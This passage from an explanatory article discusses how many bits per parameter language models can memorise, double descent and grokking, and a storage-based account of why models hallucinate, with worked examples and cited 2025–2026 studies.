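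They argue that earlier experiments used too little tuning and training, and they showed each fact to the model up to 40,000 times. Their figure is still lower than 3.6, probably in part because a model fails their test if it gets a single fact wrong, whereas Morris and colleagues also count partly learned sequences.

The adapter result is a lower bound, because the count ignores some of what the adapter learns. On one pretrained model, a random sequence initially took 1,068 bits to encode, because the model assigned higher probability to ordinary text. Training on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences. The count was still zero, because no training sequence fell below 704 bits.

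*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) aims to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. It uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link a model's size to the facts it stores. For a given number of stored bits, the estimated size at 2 bits per parameter is twice that at 4.

### From storing to generalising on real text

Morris and colleagues also trained models on 64-token passages of web text, after removing duplicates. They measured unintended memorisation relative to a large model trained on the full data. It rose as they added passages, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity.

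Test loss showed double descent, rising as the amount of data approached the model's capacity and falling quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to save space by storing what the passages have in common.

When given the first 32 tokens of a passage, models with large training sets completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so they succeeded because the text was predictable, not because they had stored it.

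The fall in unintended memorisation is weaker evidence that the models stored less. Suppose the reference model needs 250 bits to encode a passage, while a small model needs 300 bits before training on it and 270 after. Training has saved 30 bits on that passage, but the measured unintended memorisation is zero because the reference model still needs fewer bits.

Models that have not reached capacity can also generalise. In 2025, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The word usually means that test accuracy jumps long after the model has fitted its training data. The abstract of the conference version, *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), omits the word.

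Song and Ye tested whether lack of space makes models generalise, using division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, half of all possible equations make a training set of 6,328, whose answers would contain about 43,000 bits if they were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 55,000 parameters could store them all. Across their experiments, models with some spare capacity still generalised immediately, although they should have memorised first if lack of space were the cause.

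Grokking began at larger sizes, roughly where fitting random labels became as fast as learning the rule. The solution a model finds first therefore depends on how fast it can learn each one, as well as on how much it can store.

Large language models train on far more text than they could store. If they can also store 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is an average of 0.002 bits per token over 15 trillion training tokens. The model could still store some passages word for word, since capacity limits only the total.

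### Hallucination when storage runs out

To know a book's ISBN, its 13-digit identification number, a model must store most of it, as with a random string. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask which errors a model should make if it can't store all such facts. They consider a fixed list of plausible claims, of which a small random share are true. The model sees all the true claims in training and gives every claim a confidence score.

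Here each input is a claim, and its label is whether the claim is true. Because the list of claims is fixed, the information that the weights hold about which ones are true is label information. These labels are worth storing, unlike the wrong labels in the image experiments.

Guo and Li measure errors with the logarithmic loss, as in cross-entropy. They prove that the model that needs the least storage for given error levels gives every true claim the same high confidence. It gives that same confidence to a share q of the false claims, and zero confidence to the rest. When true claims are rare, the storage required per true claim is

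log₂(1/q) bits

In a long series of random sets, each containing a share q of all claims, a given set includes all n true claims with probability qⁿ. We must therefore search about 1/qⁿ sets to find one that does, and recording its position takes about n · log₂(1/q) bits. A model that stores this position can accept every claim in the set, including the false ones.

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one in every 1,024 false claims. If the facts are 10,000 valid numbers among all 10 trillion 13-digit numbers, it accepts about 10 billion invalid ones. Reducing these to 10,000 would take about 30 bits per fact.

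Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. They stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Basareh and colleagues' estimate. But when Guo and Li trained adapters for a pretrained model on 10,000 ISBNs or random numbers, they measured only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per adapter parameter. Training may therefore store far fewer bits about a given set of facts than capacity allows.

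Limited storage alone does not force a model to accept so many false claims. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions implies that a system with 10 bits per fact could accept only one false claim in about 4 million if it also rejected half of the true ones. The logarithmic loss discourages rejecting true claims, because it heavily penalises low confidence in them. Raising the confidence threshold after training would not help an optimal model, because such a model gives the same score to true claims and to the false ones it accepts.

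Facts also compete with general rules for space in the weights. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the full information I(w; S) into information about rules, about facts that the rules do not determine, and about which true claims were in the training set. Only the last part is excess memorisation. Morris and colleagues instead count a stored fact as unintended memorisation only if the reference model cannot predict it.

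Suppose a model can hold 2 million bits and must recognise 100,000 independent facts. If it uses all its space for them, it has 20 bits per fact, so it must accept at least one in every million false claims. If rules take up 500,000 bits, 15 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rises to one in 33,000. This supports the idea that capacity is limited, but qualifies the idea that a full model simply moves on to generalising, because learning a rule can leave less space for facts that no rule can replace.

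Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial facts about relationships between entities, some of which followed from others by rules. They set the threshold low enough for the model to accept every true claim, then counted the false ones it accepted. Given the same number of training facts, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information the weights held about rules or facts, so the experiment supports the predicted competition only indirectly.
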